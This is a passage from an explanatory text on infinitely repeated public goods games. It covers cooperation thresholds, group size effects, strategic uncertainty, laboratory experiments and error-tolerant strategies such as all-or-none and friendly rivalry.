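Contributing less or taking turns does not lower the threshold for δ. In any equilibrium, each contributor's expected future surplus must at least cover what she would save by free riding now. The same must then hold for the group's totals, where each unit contributed now costs its contributor 1 − r/N and each unit contributed later creates a group surplus of r − 1. When total contributions are at their highest, later totals cannot exceed the present one, so the future surplus can cover the present saving from free riding only if δ meets the same threshold. In the running example, universal free riding is therefore the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/3. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of jump, in which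 constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2 and many others appear at 1/2.

If players also care less about later payoffs, δ is the chance of another round multiplied by the weight players give to a payoff one round away. If both are 0.9, the δ to compare with the threshold is 0.81.

### How the threshold changes with group size

When r is fixed, larger groups need a higher δ:

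| Players | r = 1.2 | r = 1.6 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.583 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
| 40 | 0.829 | 0.615 | 0.487 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.832 | 0.621 | 0.495 | 0.327 |
| Limit as N grows (1/r) | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

When the return per token is fixed, larger groups need a lower δ:

| Players | r/N = 0.3 | r/N = 0.5 | r/N = 0.75 |
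|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Limit as N grows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If r is fixed, a player gains more from free riding as the group grows, but her loss when cooperation ends stays at r − 1 per round. If r/N is fixed instead, her gain from free riding stays the same as the group grows, but more partners can stop contributing, and she loses the same amount for each one who does. When r/N is 0.5, the threshold is 1/(N − 1).

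So the theory alone does not imply that larger groups cooperate less. Even with r fixed, group size has a limited effect. At r = 2, a group of a million could sustain full contribution if the chance of another round were one half, but only if everyone else would stop contributing once one person stopped.

That proviso matters more as groups grow. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, analysed repeated games in which players see only what some of the others do. When the return per token is fixed, cooperation increases with group size if more players can be expected to learn of a deviation, but when r is fixed, it increases only if a larger fraction of players can. Wolitzky concludes that larger groups will typically cooperate more with a fixed return per token and less with a fixed r, which matches the two tables. He credits Pecorino (1999) with the fixed-return result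 for the case where everyone observes everything.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also found no general relationship between group size and the minimum δ, and they cite standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need a lower δ. In their experiment, they kept the main payoffs the same in every group size, so the minimum δ was also the same. It was 1/2 with the basic payoffs and 2/3 in a version that rewarded a lone defector more. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to players' uncertainty about one another's strategies.

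### When some players never contribute

Full contribution is a demanding standard, since most real groups include people who never help. Suppose k of the N players contribute and put up with the rest, but stop for good if any of the k fails to contribute. Each contributor gets k × r/N per round. If one of them free rides, she gains 1 − r/N once and then gets 1 per round, so she loses k × r/N − 1 in every later round. The condition becomes

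δ ≥ (N − r) / (r(k − 1))

In the running example, three contributors who tolerate one free rider need a δ of at least 2/(2 × 2) = 1/2, whereas four contributors need at least 1/3. Two contributors would need a δ of 1, which is impossible in a game with an uncertain ending. The required δ is below 1 only if k is greater than N/r, the number of contributors at which each breaks even in a single round.

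With 40 players and r = 2, contributions can last only if at least 21 players contribute, and a group of 21 needs a δ of at least 0.95. With 30 contributors, the required δ falls to 0.66. If r is 20 instead, three players could keep contributing at a δ of 0.5 even if the other 37 contributed nothing. Each of the three would earn 1.5 per round, and each of the 37 would earn 2.5.

The formula also works when players differ in patience, because each contributor has to meet the condition at her own δ. If one of the four students cares so little about later rounds that her δ is effectively 0.2, her classmates' threat to stop contributing won't persuade her to contribute. The other three can still contribute if each has a δ of at least 1/2. If their δs are between 1/3 and 1/2, nobody contributes, although the three would have if the fourth student were as patient as they are.

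Tolerating free riders creates another problem, because all four players would rather be the one who earns 2.5, and the calculation does not determine which player that will be.

### The folk theorem

Full contribution and the three-person coalition are two of many equilibria. The general result that repetition can support many equilibria is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The version that best fits the public goods game is in Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). If some pattern of play gives every player a higher average payoff per round than she gets in an equilibrium of the one-shot game, then the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. The proof uses the grim trigger, in which everyone follows the pattern until someone departs from it, after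 which everyone plays the one-shot equilibrium forever. Friedman was concerned only with ordinary equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin note that these strategies are also subgame perfect.

The original folk theorem covers more outcomes in some games because it requires only that each player get more than the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. But holding someone to that payoff may hurt the punishers so much that they would not carry out the threat. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, solved this problem for players who do not discount the future, using strategies that also punish anyone who fails to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin solved it for players who do discount. With two players, any such outcome can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is high enough. With three or more, they added the condition that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there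 are players, so that the group can reward punishers individually. They showed why this condition is needed with a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The theorem fails there because the group cannot reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender.

None of these refinements is necessary in the public goods game. The worst the others can do to a player is to stop contributing, which leaves her with 1. This is also her payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, so Friedman's simpler theorem already covers every outcome in which all players get more than 1. In the running example these outcomes include some very unequal ones:

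| Pattern of play | Average payoff per round | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever contributes | 1 each | any |
| All four always contribute | 2 each | 0.33 |
| Three contribute each round, and the players take turns to be the free rider | about 1.75 each | 0.45 |
| The same three always contribute | 1.5 for each contributor, 2.5 for the free rider | 0.50 |
| One always contributes, and each of the others does so in slightly more than a third of rounds | just over 1 for the first, about 1.67 for the others | close to 1 |

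In the last pattern, one player contributes far more than her share and gains almost nothing from it. She goes along because her only alternative is a group in which nobody contributes.

Universal free riding, also in the table, is an equilibrium at every δ. If a player expects that the others will never contribute, whatever she does, each unit she gives lowers her payoff by 0.5 and does not change what they do later. Self-interested players will therefore not contribute if δ is below the threshold, but if it is above, they might contribute fully, partly, in turns or not at all.

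*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) cites two well-known complaints about the multiplicity of equilibria. The economist Jean Tirole called it "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later wrote that the theory makes no sharp predictions. Which equilibrium players choose depends on what they expect of one another, which the threshold doesn't measure.

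### What the threat depends on

The grim-trigger calculation assumes that everyone sees what happened in each round, that nobody triggers the punishment by mistake, and that the players carry it out.

When all the players are supposed to contribute, they need to see only the total, but even that may not be possible. Wolitzky gives the example of a village school, to which some families give money and others labour. Nobody sees all the contributions, and the quality of the school may not become clear for years. Delay alone raises the required δ. In the running example, it would rise from 0.33 to 0.58 if the players found out about a free rider one round late, so that she enjoyed two rounds of their contributions instead of one. Theorists have proved folk theorems for players who see only what their neighbours do, but *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) points out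 that several of these proofs assume that players can also make announcements to the whole group.

Players who do see a defection may still not carry out the threat. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, but all of them might gain by abandoning it together. After one act of free riding, the four players would each earn 1 per round indefinitely when they could earn 2. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that players who can talk may agree to start afresh, and that in many games this prospect limits how much cooperation a group can sustain. If the four players always forgave a free rider immediately, she would lose nothing, and no δ would be high enough to deter her. If they waited one round before contributing again, she would gain 0.5 and then lose 1 with probability δ, so a δ of 1/2 would be enough.

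The threat also weakens if players would still do fairly well after cooperation ends. *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* (İriş, 2025) studies a rule that requires everyone to contribute a minimum amount, lower than what the group has agreed on. Such a rule makes everyone better off in a single round, but in the repeated game İriş analysed, it made long-term cooperation harder to sustain. The linear game is an exception. If each player in the running example had to give at least 0.4 of a unit, the gain from free riding would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and the later loss from 1 to 0.6 per round, so the threshold would still be 1/3.

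## Judging whether players will risk contributing

In the running example, a player who is sure that the other three will follow the grim trigger does best to contribute whenever δ is above 1/3, but at the start of a game she can't be sure. If even one of them keeps his endowment in the first round, the grim trigger ends all contributions, and she has given up half a unit without gaining any later cooperation. He could do this rationally, because universal free riding is also an equilibrium and he may expect it. She does not know which of several possible strategies the others will follow, a problem game theorists call strategic uncertainty.

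### The belief a player needs

Suppose a player chooses between two strategies, the grim trigger and always free riding. She thinks each of the other players will independently follow the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always free ride.

In the first round she receives her share of whatever the others contribute, whichever strategy she picks. The only difference is what her own contribution costs her, 1 − r/N. From the second round on, her choice matters in just one case, when all N − 1 others began by contributing. If she did so too, she now gets r per round instead of 1, for an expected δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. In every other case contributions stop and she gets 1 per round. The grim trigger therefore does at least as well as always free riding when

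p^(N − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) × (r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/N

Solving this for p gives the belief she needs:

p ≥ [(1 − r/N)/(r − 1) × (1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1))

With δ = 5/6, the value in the die-rolling experiment by Anderson and colleagues, a player expects five more rounds. In the running example, contributing costs her 0.5 for certain and brings an extra 5 if the other three also contribute. She therefore needs at least a 10% chance that all three will, so p, the chance she gives each of them, must be at least the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46. If p is 40%, the chance that all three contribute is 6.4%, and the later gain averages 0.32, less than the cost. If p is 50%, the gain averages 0.625, and she should contribute.

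The required p falls to 0.38 when δ is 0.9 and rises to 0.79 when δ is 0.5. At the equilibrium threshold, where δ is 1/3, p must be 1. Passing the grim-trigger test by a small margin is therefore of little practical use, because players would contribute only if they were almost certain that the others would too.

| Players | r | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Chance needed that all the others contribute (δ = 5/6) | Belief needed about each (δ = 5/6) |
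|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.11 | 2.5% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.44 | 16% | 0.82 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.49 | 19% | 0.96 |

The pair and the group of four have the same equilibrium threshold, and a player in either needs a 10% chance that everyone else will contribute. That means one other person in the pair and three in the group of four.

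When the return per token stays at 0.5 and the group grows from four to ten, the equilibrium condition becomes easier to meet, but a player needs more confidence in each of the others. She has more to gain from full cooperation, so a 2.5% chance of it is enough, but she now depends on nine people instead of three. If every player has a 60% chance of starting with a contribution, the chance that all the others contribute is 22% in the group of four, which is more than enough, but only 1% in the group of ten, which is too low. Someone who calculated only the threshold would wrongly judge the larger group to be safer.

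### Risk dominance and the basin of attraction

In economics, the basin of attraction of always free riding is the range of beliefs at which that strategy earns more. In the running example at δ = 5/6, this range is 0 to 0.46. The name comes from the study of dynamic systems. If players kept switching to whichever strategy earned more, a population that started inside this range would end up with everyone free riding.

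John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a related idea, risk dominance, for one-shot games. In the version used here, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks each of the others is equally likely to use either of the two strategies. The grim trigger is therefore risk dominant when the required belief is below 0.5. In the running example, this requires a δ of at least 0.8, or four expected further rounds. In the group of ten, it requires 64 expected further rounds if r is 5 and about 410 if r is 2.

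These measures predict behaviour fairly well in two-player games. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) estimates how cooperation varies with the required belief, using data assembled by Dal Bó and Fréchette from 996 participants in 18 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was consistently low when the required belief was above 0.5. Below that point, it rose as the required belief fell. By these estimates, 84% of experienced players would cooperate in the first round when the required belief is 0.04, 50% when it is 0.33 and 24% when it is 0.69.

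### Larger groups with the same threshold

In the linear game with a fixed r, a larger group raises both the equilibrium threshold and the required belief, so a drop in cooperation could come from either. Martínez-Martínez and Normann separated the two by choosing payoffs that kept the threshold the same for every group size. Their condition for contributing reduces to the formula above when the payoffs are linear.

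Each session normally had 24 people, who played 21 repeated games. For every game, the researchers divided them into five new groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game stopped at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. The screen showed what share of the group was cooperating but not who.

Average cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. With experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in larger groups. Groups of four or more lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game, and they seldom or never had everyone cooperating at once. Huck, Normann and Oechssler used the phrase "two are few and four are many" to sum up a similar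 difference between small and larger groups in earlier experiments with competing firms.

The researchers also varied the payoffs, starting from the basic set of 18, 14, 10 and 6. Reducing the lone cooperator's payoff from 6 to 2 lowered cooperation by about 9 percentage points, even though it does not change the equilibrium threshold. The threshold stays the same because a player who is certain that the others will cooperate never expects to cooperate alone. The drop is good evidence that players weigh a risk that is not included in the threshold. The change does affect the belief calculation, because a player who doubts the others expects a bigger loss in the first round.

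Raising the lone defector's payoff from 18 to 22, which also raises the threshold, lowered cooperation by about 12 points. As Martínez-Martínez and Normann had expected, group size made less difference with either change than with the basic payoffs. Even pairs cooperated less, so cooperation had less room to fall in larger groups. With the lone defector's payoff at 22, group size had no statistically significant effect.

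The results match the direction of the formula's predictions much better than their level. Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculated that, with the basic payoffs, a player needed a belief of only 0.002 in a pair, 0.12 in a group of four and 0.45 in a group of nine. All of these are below 0.5, so cooperating was risk dominant in every group size, but cooperation still collapsed in the groups of four.

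Part of the discrepancy may come from treating each tenth of a second as a round, which gives a δ of 0.9983. People cannot respond to one another that fast. If a response takes a full second, the required belief rises to 0.26 in groups of four and 0.60 in groups of nine. The figure for groups of nine then fits what happened, but the figure for groups of four still looks too low.

### Starting with a small contribution

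A player who doubts the others might want to contribute only part of her endowment. In the linear game, contributing half as much halves both the immediate cost and the later gain, so she must be just as confident in the others for it to be worthwhile. But she would lose less if she were wrong, and she could give more once others had followed. Some theorists expect cooperation to develop gradually in this way.

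It did not in the three sessions where Martínez-Martínez and Normann let participants choose intermediate levels with a slider. Only a handful of pairs came close to cooperating fully. Too few players were willing to raise their own level and wait for others to match it. Larger groups still cooperated less, but the changes in payoffs no longer had a significant effect on average.

*Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022) found no such harm. In the experiment, one member of each pair had 6 points and could give some up to benefit the other, and the roles alternated from round to round. In the version closest to a linear public goods game, each point given up was worth 2.5 to the recipient. Every participant played some repeated games with a fixed partner and others in a group of 12, where the researchers paired members at random each round.

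Allowing partial gifts made no difference in the fixed pairs. In the groups of 12 it raised cooperation, by about half in some versions, and fewer people free rode throughout. The gain disappeared in a version where only large gifts produced much benefit. These were pairwise exchanges in which only one person decided at a time, so they are further from the public goods game than Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment. Still, the two results together are evidence against any general rule that graded choices help or hurt cooperation.

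### Do players judge the others separately?

The formula raises p to the power of the number of other players, which is correct only if a player regards their choices as independent. If she instead expects either all of them or none of them to follow the grim trigger, p is the chance that they all contribute. In the running example at δ = 5/6, she would then need a p of 0.1 instead of 0.46, and adding more players would not make contributing riskier.

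Boczoń and colleagues designed an experiment to test which assumption fits behaviour better. Participants played 20 repeated games in groups of two, four or ten, with a 3/4 chance of another round. In each round a player earned $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if nobody did. Cooperating always cost the same amount, $9 in one version and $1 in the other.

Unlike in the linear game, a player in Boczoń and colleagues' game benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. In the linear game each contributor adds the same amount to the pool, so in the running example three contributors earn 1.5 each even though the fourth player free rides. In the $9 version of Boczoń and colleagues' game, three cooperators with one defector would each earn $2, no more than a lone cooperator would. Participants learned only whether all the others had cooperated, so the cooperators in a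 group that fell one short could not tell how close it had come.

The belief formula is the same in spite of this, because it already assumes that one defection ends cooperation. A player expects three more rounds, in which full cooperation is worth an extra $27. She needs a one-in-three chance that all the others cooperate if the cost is $9, and a one-in-27 chance if it is $1. The researchers chose group sizes that would set the two assumptions against each other:

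| | 2 players, $9 cost | 4 players, $9 cost | 4 players, $1 cost | 10 players, $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief needed if choices are independent | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Belief needed if the others all act alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 50% | 4% | 79% | 36% |
| Cooperation in later rounds | 45% | 1% | 41% | 19% |

The cooperation rates come from the last five games, when participants had experience. At either cost, groups of four cooperated far less than pairs, which would not be expected if players thought the others would all act alike. The independent version predicts cooperation in later rounds well. Pairs with a $9 cost and groups of four with a $1 cost have the same required belief, and they cooperated at nearly the same rate.

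The formula fits first-round choices less well. With a required belief of 0.69, the cooperation rate was 4% in one case and 36% in the other. Self-interested calculation can't easily explain the 36%, because at that rate the chance that all nine others cooperate is about one in 10,000, and risking $1 brought an expected gain of less than a cent. Perhaps participants thought a dollar was worth risking, or some of them cared what the others earned. Boczoń and colleagues found more people who cooperated unconditionally when the cost was $1. The formula is therefore a better guide to whether cooperation will last than to how many people will try it.

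They also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When participants moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60%. When others moved from pairs to groups of four, cooperation stayed high for a while and then sank to 17% by the last game. So the cooperation built up in pairs did not last when the group size suddenly doubled. A gradual increase might turn out differently, as it did in Weber's experiment on a related coordination game, which the paper cites.

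### Removing the uncertainty

If doubt about the other players prevents cooperation, removing that doubt should restore it. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, removed it by replacing people with computer players. Each community had 12 members, whom the researchers divided at random into groups of six in every round. The computer players cooperated until they met someone who defected, and defected from then on. Participants knew this rule and knew how many of the 12 were human. The payoffs and the 3/4 chance of another round made cooperation by everyone an equilibrium in all the versions below.

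| Humans in the community of 12 | Cooperation by humans, all rounds | Cooperation by humans who had not yet met or committed a defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% |
| 2 | 42% | 62% |
| 6 (two sessions) | 6% and 10% | 11% and 38% |

People who faced only computer players cooperated most of the time, and more as they gained experience. They evidently understood that defecting would lower their later payoffs. Replacing one of the 11 computer players with a person cut cooperation by about half. The pattern is much the same in the right-hand column, which leaves out players who were already retaliating, so most of the decline reflects what people expected of one another. The samples were small, with 10 participants in the version with one human and 18 in the version with two. Meeting a new group each round also makes cooperation harder than in the ordinary game, where a group stays together.

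Boczoń and colleagues removed the uncertainty by letting players talk. In the game with the least cooperation, which had four players and a $9 cost, they let the players exchange free-form messages before each repeated game, starting with the eleventh. First-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to 99%, and cooperation in later rounds reached 81%. The payoffs had not changed, so the incentives had not caused the earlier failure.

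Talking did much less when the incentives were weak. In another version, the chance of a further round was 1/2, exactly the equilibrium threshold for these payoffs, where even a player who is certain the others will cooperate gains nothing by cooperating. Messages brought first-round cooperation to 30%, but only 4% of later choices were cooperative. It is therefore worth checking that δ is comfortably above the threshold before arranging a meeting to build trust in a real group.

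### Other strategies and linked beliefs

Comparing only two strategies keeps the calculation short. The choice is reasonable because always free riding is the worst equilibrium for the group, and the grim trigger can sustain full contribution at a lower δ than any milder threat. But real players also use other strategies. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's groups of three recovered on average after an early decline, which could not happen if everyone followed the grim trigger. Participants in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment were much more forgiving after a failed round when cooperating cost $1 than when it cost $9.

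A more forgiving strategy can lower the required belief in the linear game. Suppose that, in the running example, the alternative to always free riding is to contribute in the first round and, if at least three of the four players did so, to keep contributing for as long as all the first-round contributors do. At δ = 5/6, a player then needs a belief of about 0.36 instead of 0.46, because one free rider in the first round no longer ends cooperation.

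However, the tolerant strategy also stops being worthwhile if her belief is above about 0.62, because she then thinks the other three will probably all contribute, which would let her free ride and earn 2.5 per round. Tolerance makes contributing safer for a player who doubts the others but less attractive to one who trusts them.

Boczoń and colleagues tested a game with this problem. Four people played with the $9 cost, but only two had to cooperate for everyone to benefit, so each player would have preferred to be one of the two who benefited without paying. Groups succeeded in only 26% of rounds, compared with 36% for pairs in which both players had to cooperate. The researchers calculated that no belief about the other players would justify starting to cooperate in this game. This correctly predicted that the groups would do worse than pairs, but it also implied that they would do worse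 than groups in which all four had to cooperate. They did better, since groups that needed all four never succeeded in the last five repeated games, which the researchers used for the comparison.

The assumption of independent beliefs matters most in large groups. Boczoń and colleagues estimated how much weight players put on the possibility that the others would all act alike, and found about 9% from first-round choices and 3% from later ones. A weight of 9% lowers the required belief only from 0.46 to 0.41 in the running example, and from 0.82 to 0.77 with ten players and r = 2.

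With ten players and r = 5, the same 9% chance that the others all choose alike lowers the required belief from 0.66 to 0.28. A player in this group needs only a 2.5% chance that all nine others contribute, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that they choose alike. Anyone applying the formula to a large group with a high r should therefore find out whether its members have a reason to do so, such as a long-standing custom or advice they have all heard.

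## Choosing a strategy that survives mistakes and free riders

The calculations so far assume that players always do what they intend. Real players forget, misread the rules or press the wrong key, and under the grim trigger one such slip ends contributions for good. Suppose each player in the running example does the opposite of what she intends in 1% of rounds. All four act as intended in about 96% of rounds, so the first slip comes around round 25 on average, or around round 3 in a group of 40.

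A higher δ makes free riding less attractive, but it also makes games longer, so slips are more likely. About 29% of games contain at least one slip when δ is 0.9, and about 80% do when δ is 0.99.

A better strategy has to restore contributions after a mistake and still make deliberate free riding unprofitable. This is difficult because a mistake and deliberate free riding look the same in the round when they happen.

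### Tolerating a few missing contributions

Tit for tat extends naturally to groups. A player contributes in the first round, and after that contributes if at least k of the others did so in the previous round. With four players, k can be 1, 2 or 3.

Suppose Anna, Ben, Clara and Dan are playing with k set to 3, and Anna fails to contribute by mistake. Ben, Clara and Dan have each seen only two others contribute, so they keep their endowments in the next round. Anna saw three contributions, so she contributes alone. After that, nobody has seen three others contribute, so the group is stuck at zero contributions, as it would be under the grim trigger.

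If k is 2, Ben still sees Clara and Dan contributing, so he keeps contributing, and so do they. The group loses only Anna's missing contribution. But Anna can now keep her endowment in every round and earn 2.5 each time, while the other three go on contributing and earn 1.5. If Anna and Ben both slip in the same round, Clara and Dan stop while Anna and Ben resume, and the two pairs then take turns contributing until someone slips again.

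A threshold of 2 suits a group that includes someone who never contributes. Each of the other three is then indispensable, because if one stops, the remaining two each see only one other contribution and stop as well. This is the three-person coalition from the earlier calculation, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. However, k has to match the number of permanent free riders. If it allows for more of them than there are, someone can stop contributing without causing the others to stop.

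In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied how these strategies could become common in a population where almost everyone free rides, if groups form at random and successful strategies spread. While reciprocators are rare, a larger group is far less likely than a pair to consist entirely of them. A strict threshold therefore makes it very hard for reciprocators to spread at first, although it keeps free riders out once reciprocators are common. A lenient threshold makes that initial spread easier but later lets free riders in. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

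The belief formula from the previous section implies that, in groups of four with δ = 5/6, strict reciprocators earn more than free riders only once they make up 46% of the population.

Reciprocators would meet more often if groups consisted of relatives, who tend to behave alike. Models by Boyd and others suggested that this helps much less in large groups than in pairs. Later theorists objected that those models treated each relative's strategy as independent of the other relatives' strategies. In a real family, if one relative shares a player's strategy, the others are more likely to share it too, so groups with enough reciprocators should be more common than the models implied.

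### Punishing for one round

Players can also respond to every missing contribution but stop responding after a fixed time. Under the all-or-none strategy, a player contributes if everyone did so in the last round or if nobody did, and otherwise keeps her endowment. After a slip, the four players' payoffs are as follows:

| Round | What the players do | Anna's payoff | Payoff of each other player |
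|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four contribute | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Anna slips and the others contribute | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Nobody contributes, because round 2 was mixed | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | All four contribute, because nobody did in round 3 | 2 | 2 |

The players need no signal or agreement to start contributing again. They all see the same mixed round, so they all stop together. They can then resume from that unanimous round.

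The same table shows when deliberate free riding is unprofitable. Anna gains 1 − r/N in round 2 and loses r − 1 in round 3, which takes place with probability δ. From round 4 on, everything is as if she had contributed. She therefore gains nothing by free riding if

δ(r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/N

In the running example, δ must be at least 1/2, as in the earlier example where the group waits one round before contributing again. Anna also has no reason to contribute in round 3. Doing so would immediately lower her payoff by 0.5, and it would make the round mixed, which would delay the group's return to contributing.

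The required δ equals (1 − r/N)/(r − 1), the ratio of cost to gain used earlier to measure the severity of the dilemma. When this ratio is above 1, one round of punishment is not enough at any δ. With four players and a factor of 1.6, the usual values in laboratory experiments, the ratio is exactly 1, so all-or-none would work only if the game were certain to continue.

### Longer punishment when r is low

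If one round without contributions is not enough to deter free riders, the players can withhold for longer. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) analysed a version in which a player contributes only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone or no one contributed. A mistake therefore leads to k rounds without contributions. They derived this version from three requirements: players keep contributing after full contribution, they return to it within a limited time after any mistake, and they answer each defection with at least k rounds of defection. They proved that any strategy meeting all three amounts to all-or-none.

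Without discounting, k must be at least (1 − r/N)/(r − 1). With an uncertain ending, the condition is

(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) × (r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/N

In the running example, two rounds of punishment lower the required δ from 0.50 to 0.37, close to the grim trigger's 0.33.

The price of a longer punishment is that each slip costs more. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, worked out how often players contribute in a long game when all of them use all-or-none and each slips with probability ε:

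ε + (1 − 2ε) × [(1 − ε)ᴺ + εᴺ]ᵏ

All the players always intend the same thing, so a round is unanimous if nobody slips or everybody does. The expression in square brackets is the probability of this. The players intend to contribute only after k unanimous rounds in a row. The remaining terms account for slips in the present round.

For four players, a δ of 0.9 and slips in 1% of decisions, the two formulas give:

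| r | Cost divided by gain | Rounds of punishment needed | Share of decisions in which players contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 95% |
| 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 91% |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 5 | 81% |
| 1.1 | 7.25 | 16 | 53% |

Mistakes reduce cooperation more in larger groups because someone makes one more often. With one round of punishment, players contribute 90% of the time in groups of ten and 67% of the time in groups of 40. With five rounds, those rates fall to 60% and 14%. All-or-none therefore works best in small groups with a fairly high multiplication factor r.

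Zhang and colleagues propose a more tolerant version. After a long enough run of unanimous rounds, players overlook a single mixed one, but they punish the next if it comes too soon. With four rounds of punishment and a required run of five unanimous rounds, their formula gives a contribution rate of 96% for four players, compared with 84% for ordinary all-or-none. The strategy did well in their simulations against simple strategies that react only to the last round, but a player who counts rounds could exploit it. In the running example, such a player can free ride every time the group is due to overlook a mixed round, and gain 0.5 each time without punishment.

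### What spreads in simulated populations

Theorists also simulate populations in which players copy higher-earning strategies and occasionally try new ones, because an equilibrium calculation does not show that anyone would adopt a strategy.

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied every strategy that depends only on how many group members contributed in the previous round, which gives 64 strategies for groups of four and 4,096 for groups of ten. A population of 100 formed random groups that played for 25 rounds on average, with a 5% chance of a slip. In groups of every size from two to ten, the strategies that prevailed most of the time called for contributing after a unanimous round, in which either everyone or no one had contributed. They usually called for withholding after a mixed round, though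 less consistently in larger groups. When slips happened more than about one time in ten, players evolved to treat nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous.

All-or-none players last partly because they earn more than unconditional contributors. If three of them share a group with one unconditional contributor, a slip leads them to withhold while she keeps contributing, so every later round is mixed. They then earn 1.5 each per round and she earns 0.5. This disadvantage keeps unconditional contributors from spreading and making it easier for free riders to invade, as they can among players who use a threshold version of tit for tat.

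All-or-none players do less well against free riders. Suppose Anna never contributes. The other three contribute, stop after the mixed round, and contribute again after a round in which nobody did, so she exploits them every second round. She averages 1.75 and they average 1.25. She would have averaged 2 by contributing, so the strategy is still an equilibrium, but a population of free riders is hard to displace. In a long version of the running example, all-or-none players earn more than free riders only if they already make up 79% of the population. In groups of ten with r = 2, they need about 98%. Punishing for five rounds instead of one reduces the 79% to 46%, because free riders can then exploit them less often.

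Pinheiro and colleagues found the same kind of barrier, which shrinks as r rises. The effect of r matters for their conclusion that all-or-none prevails whatever the group size. In that comparison they kept the return per token at 0.85, so players lost only 0.15 on each token they contributed, and r rose from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten.

With r fixed, group size strongly affects which strategies last. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, calculated the proportion of cooperative strategies that no newcomer could displace by earning more. This proportion fell as groups grew, while the equivalent proportion for uncooperative strategies rose. In small groups, a longer memory raised the proportion for cooperative strategies because players could punish rare defections more effectively.

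Stewart and Plotkin then let memory evolve along with behaviour in a population of ten, with a multiplication factor r of 1.2. When the ten played in pairs, memories lengthened and cooperative strategies took over. When all ten played in one group, uncooperative strategies stayed dominant, and memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations. The second case is extreme, because a free rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group and round, and here there were no other groups whose success anyone could copy. They also proved that some cooperative strategies can resist every invader in a group of any size, provided the population is large enough compared with the group.

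In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of pairs, players who remembered one round reached substantial cooperation only if its benefit to the partner was more than twice its cost. With a memory of two rounds, 1.5 times the cost was enough. At that ratio, all-or-none with two rounds of punishment becomes an equilibrium.

### Making the offender repay

Under all-or-none, Anna's slip left her better off than the others, with 3.5 over rounds 2 and 3 compared with 2.5 for each of them. A strategy that made her repay the difference would remove a persistent free rider's advantage.

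Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed one for any number of players. They call it a friendly rival because players who use it cooperate fully with one another but never let anyone else earn more than they do in the long run. Each player remembers the last 2N − 1 rounds, seven in a group of four, and follows five rules:

- **Cooperate:** contribute if everyone did in the last round.
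- **Accept:** if the last round of full contribution is still in memory, and nobody has withheld more often than you since then, contribute.
- **Punish:** if that round is still in memory, but someone has withheld more often than you since then, keep your endowment.
- **Recover:** if nobody remembers a round of full contribution, contribute if all players but one did in the last round.
- **Defect:** in every other case, keep your endowment.

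The first three rules apply only while no two players' totals of withheld contributions over the remembered rounds differ by N or more.

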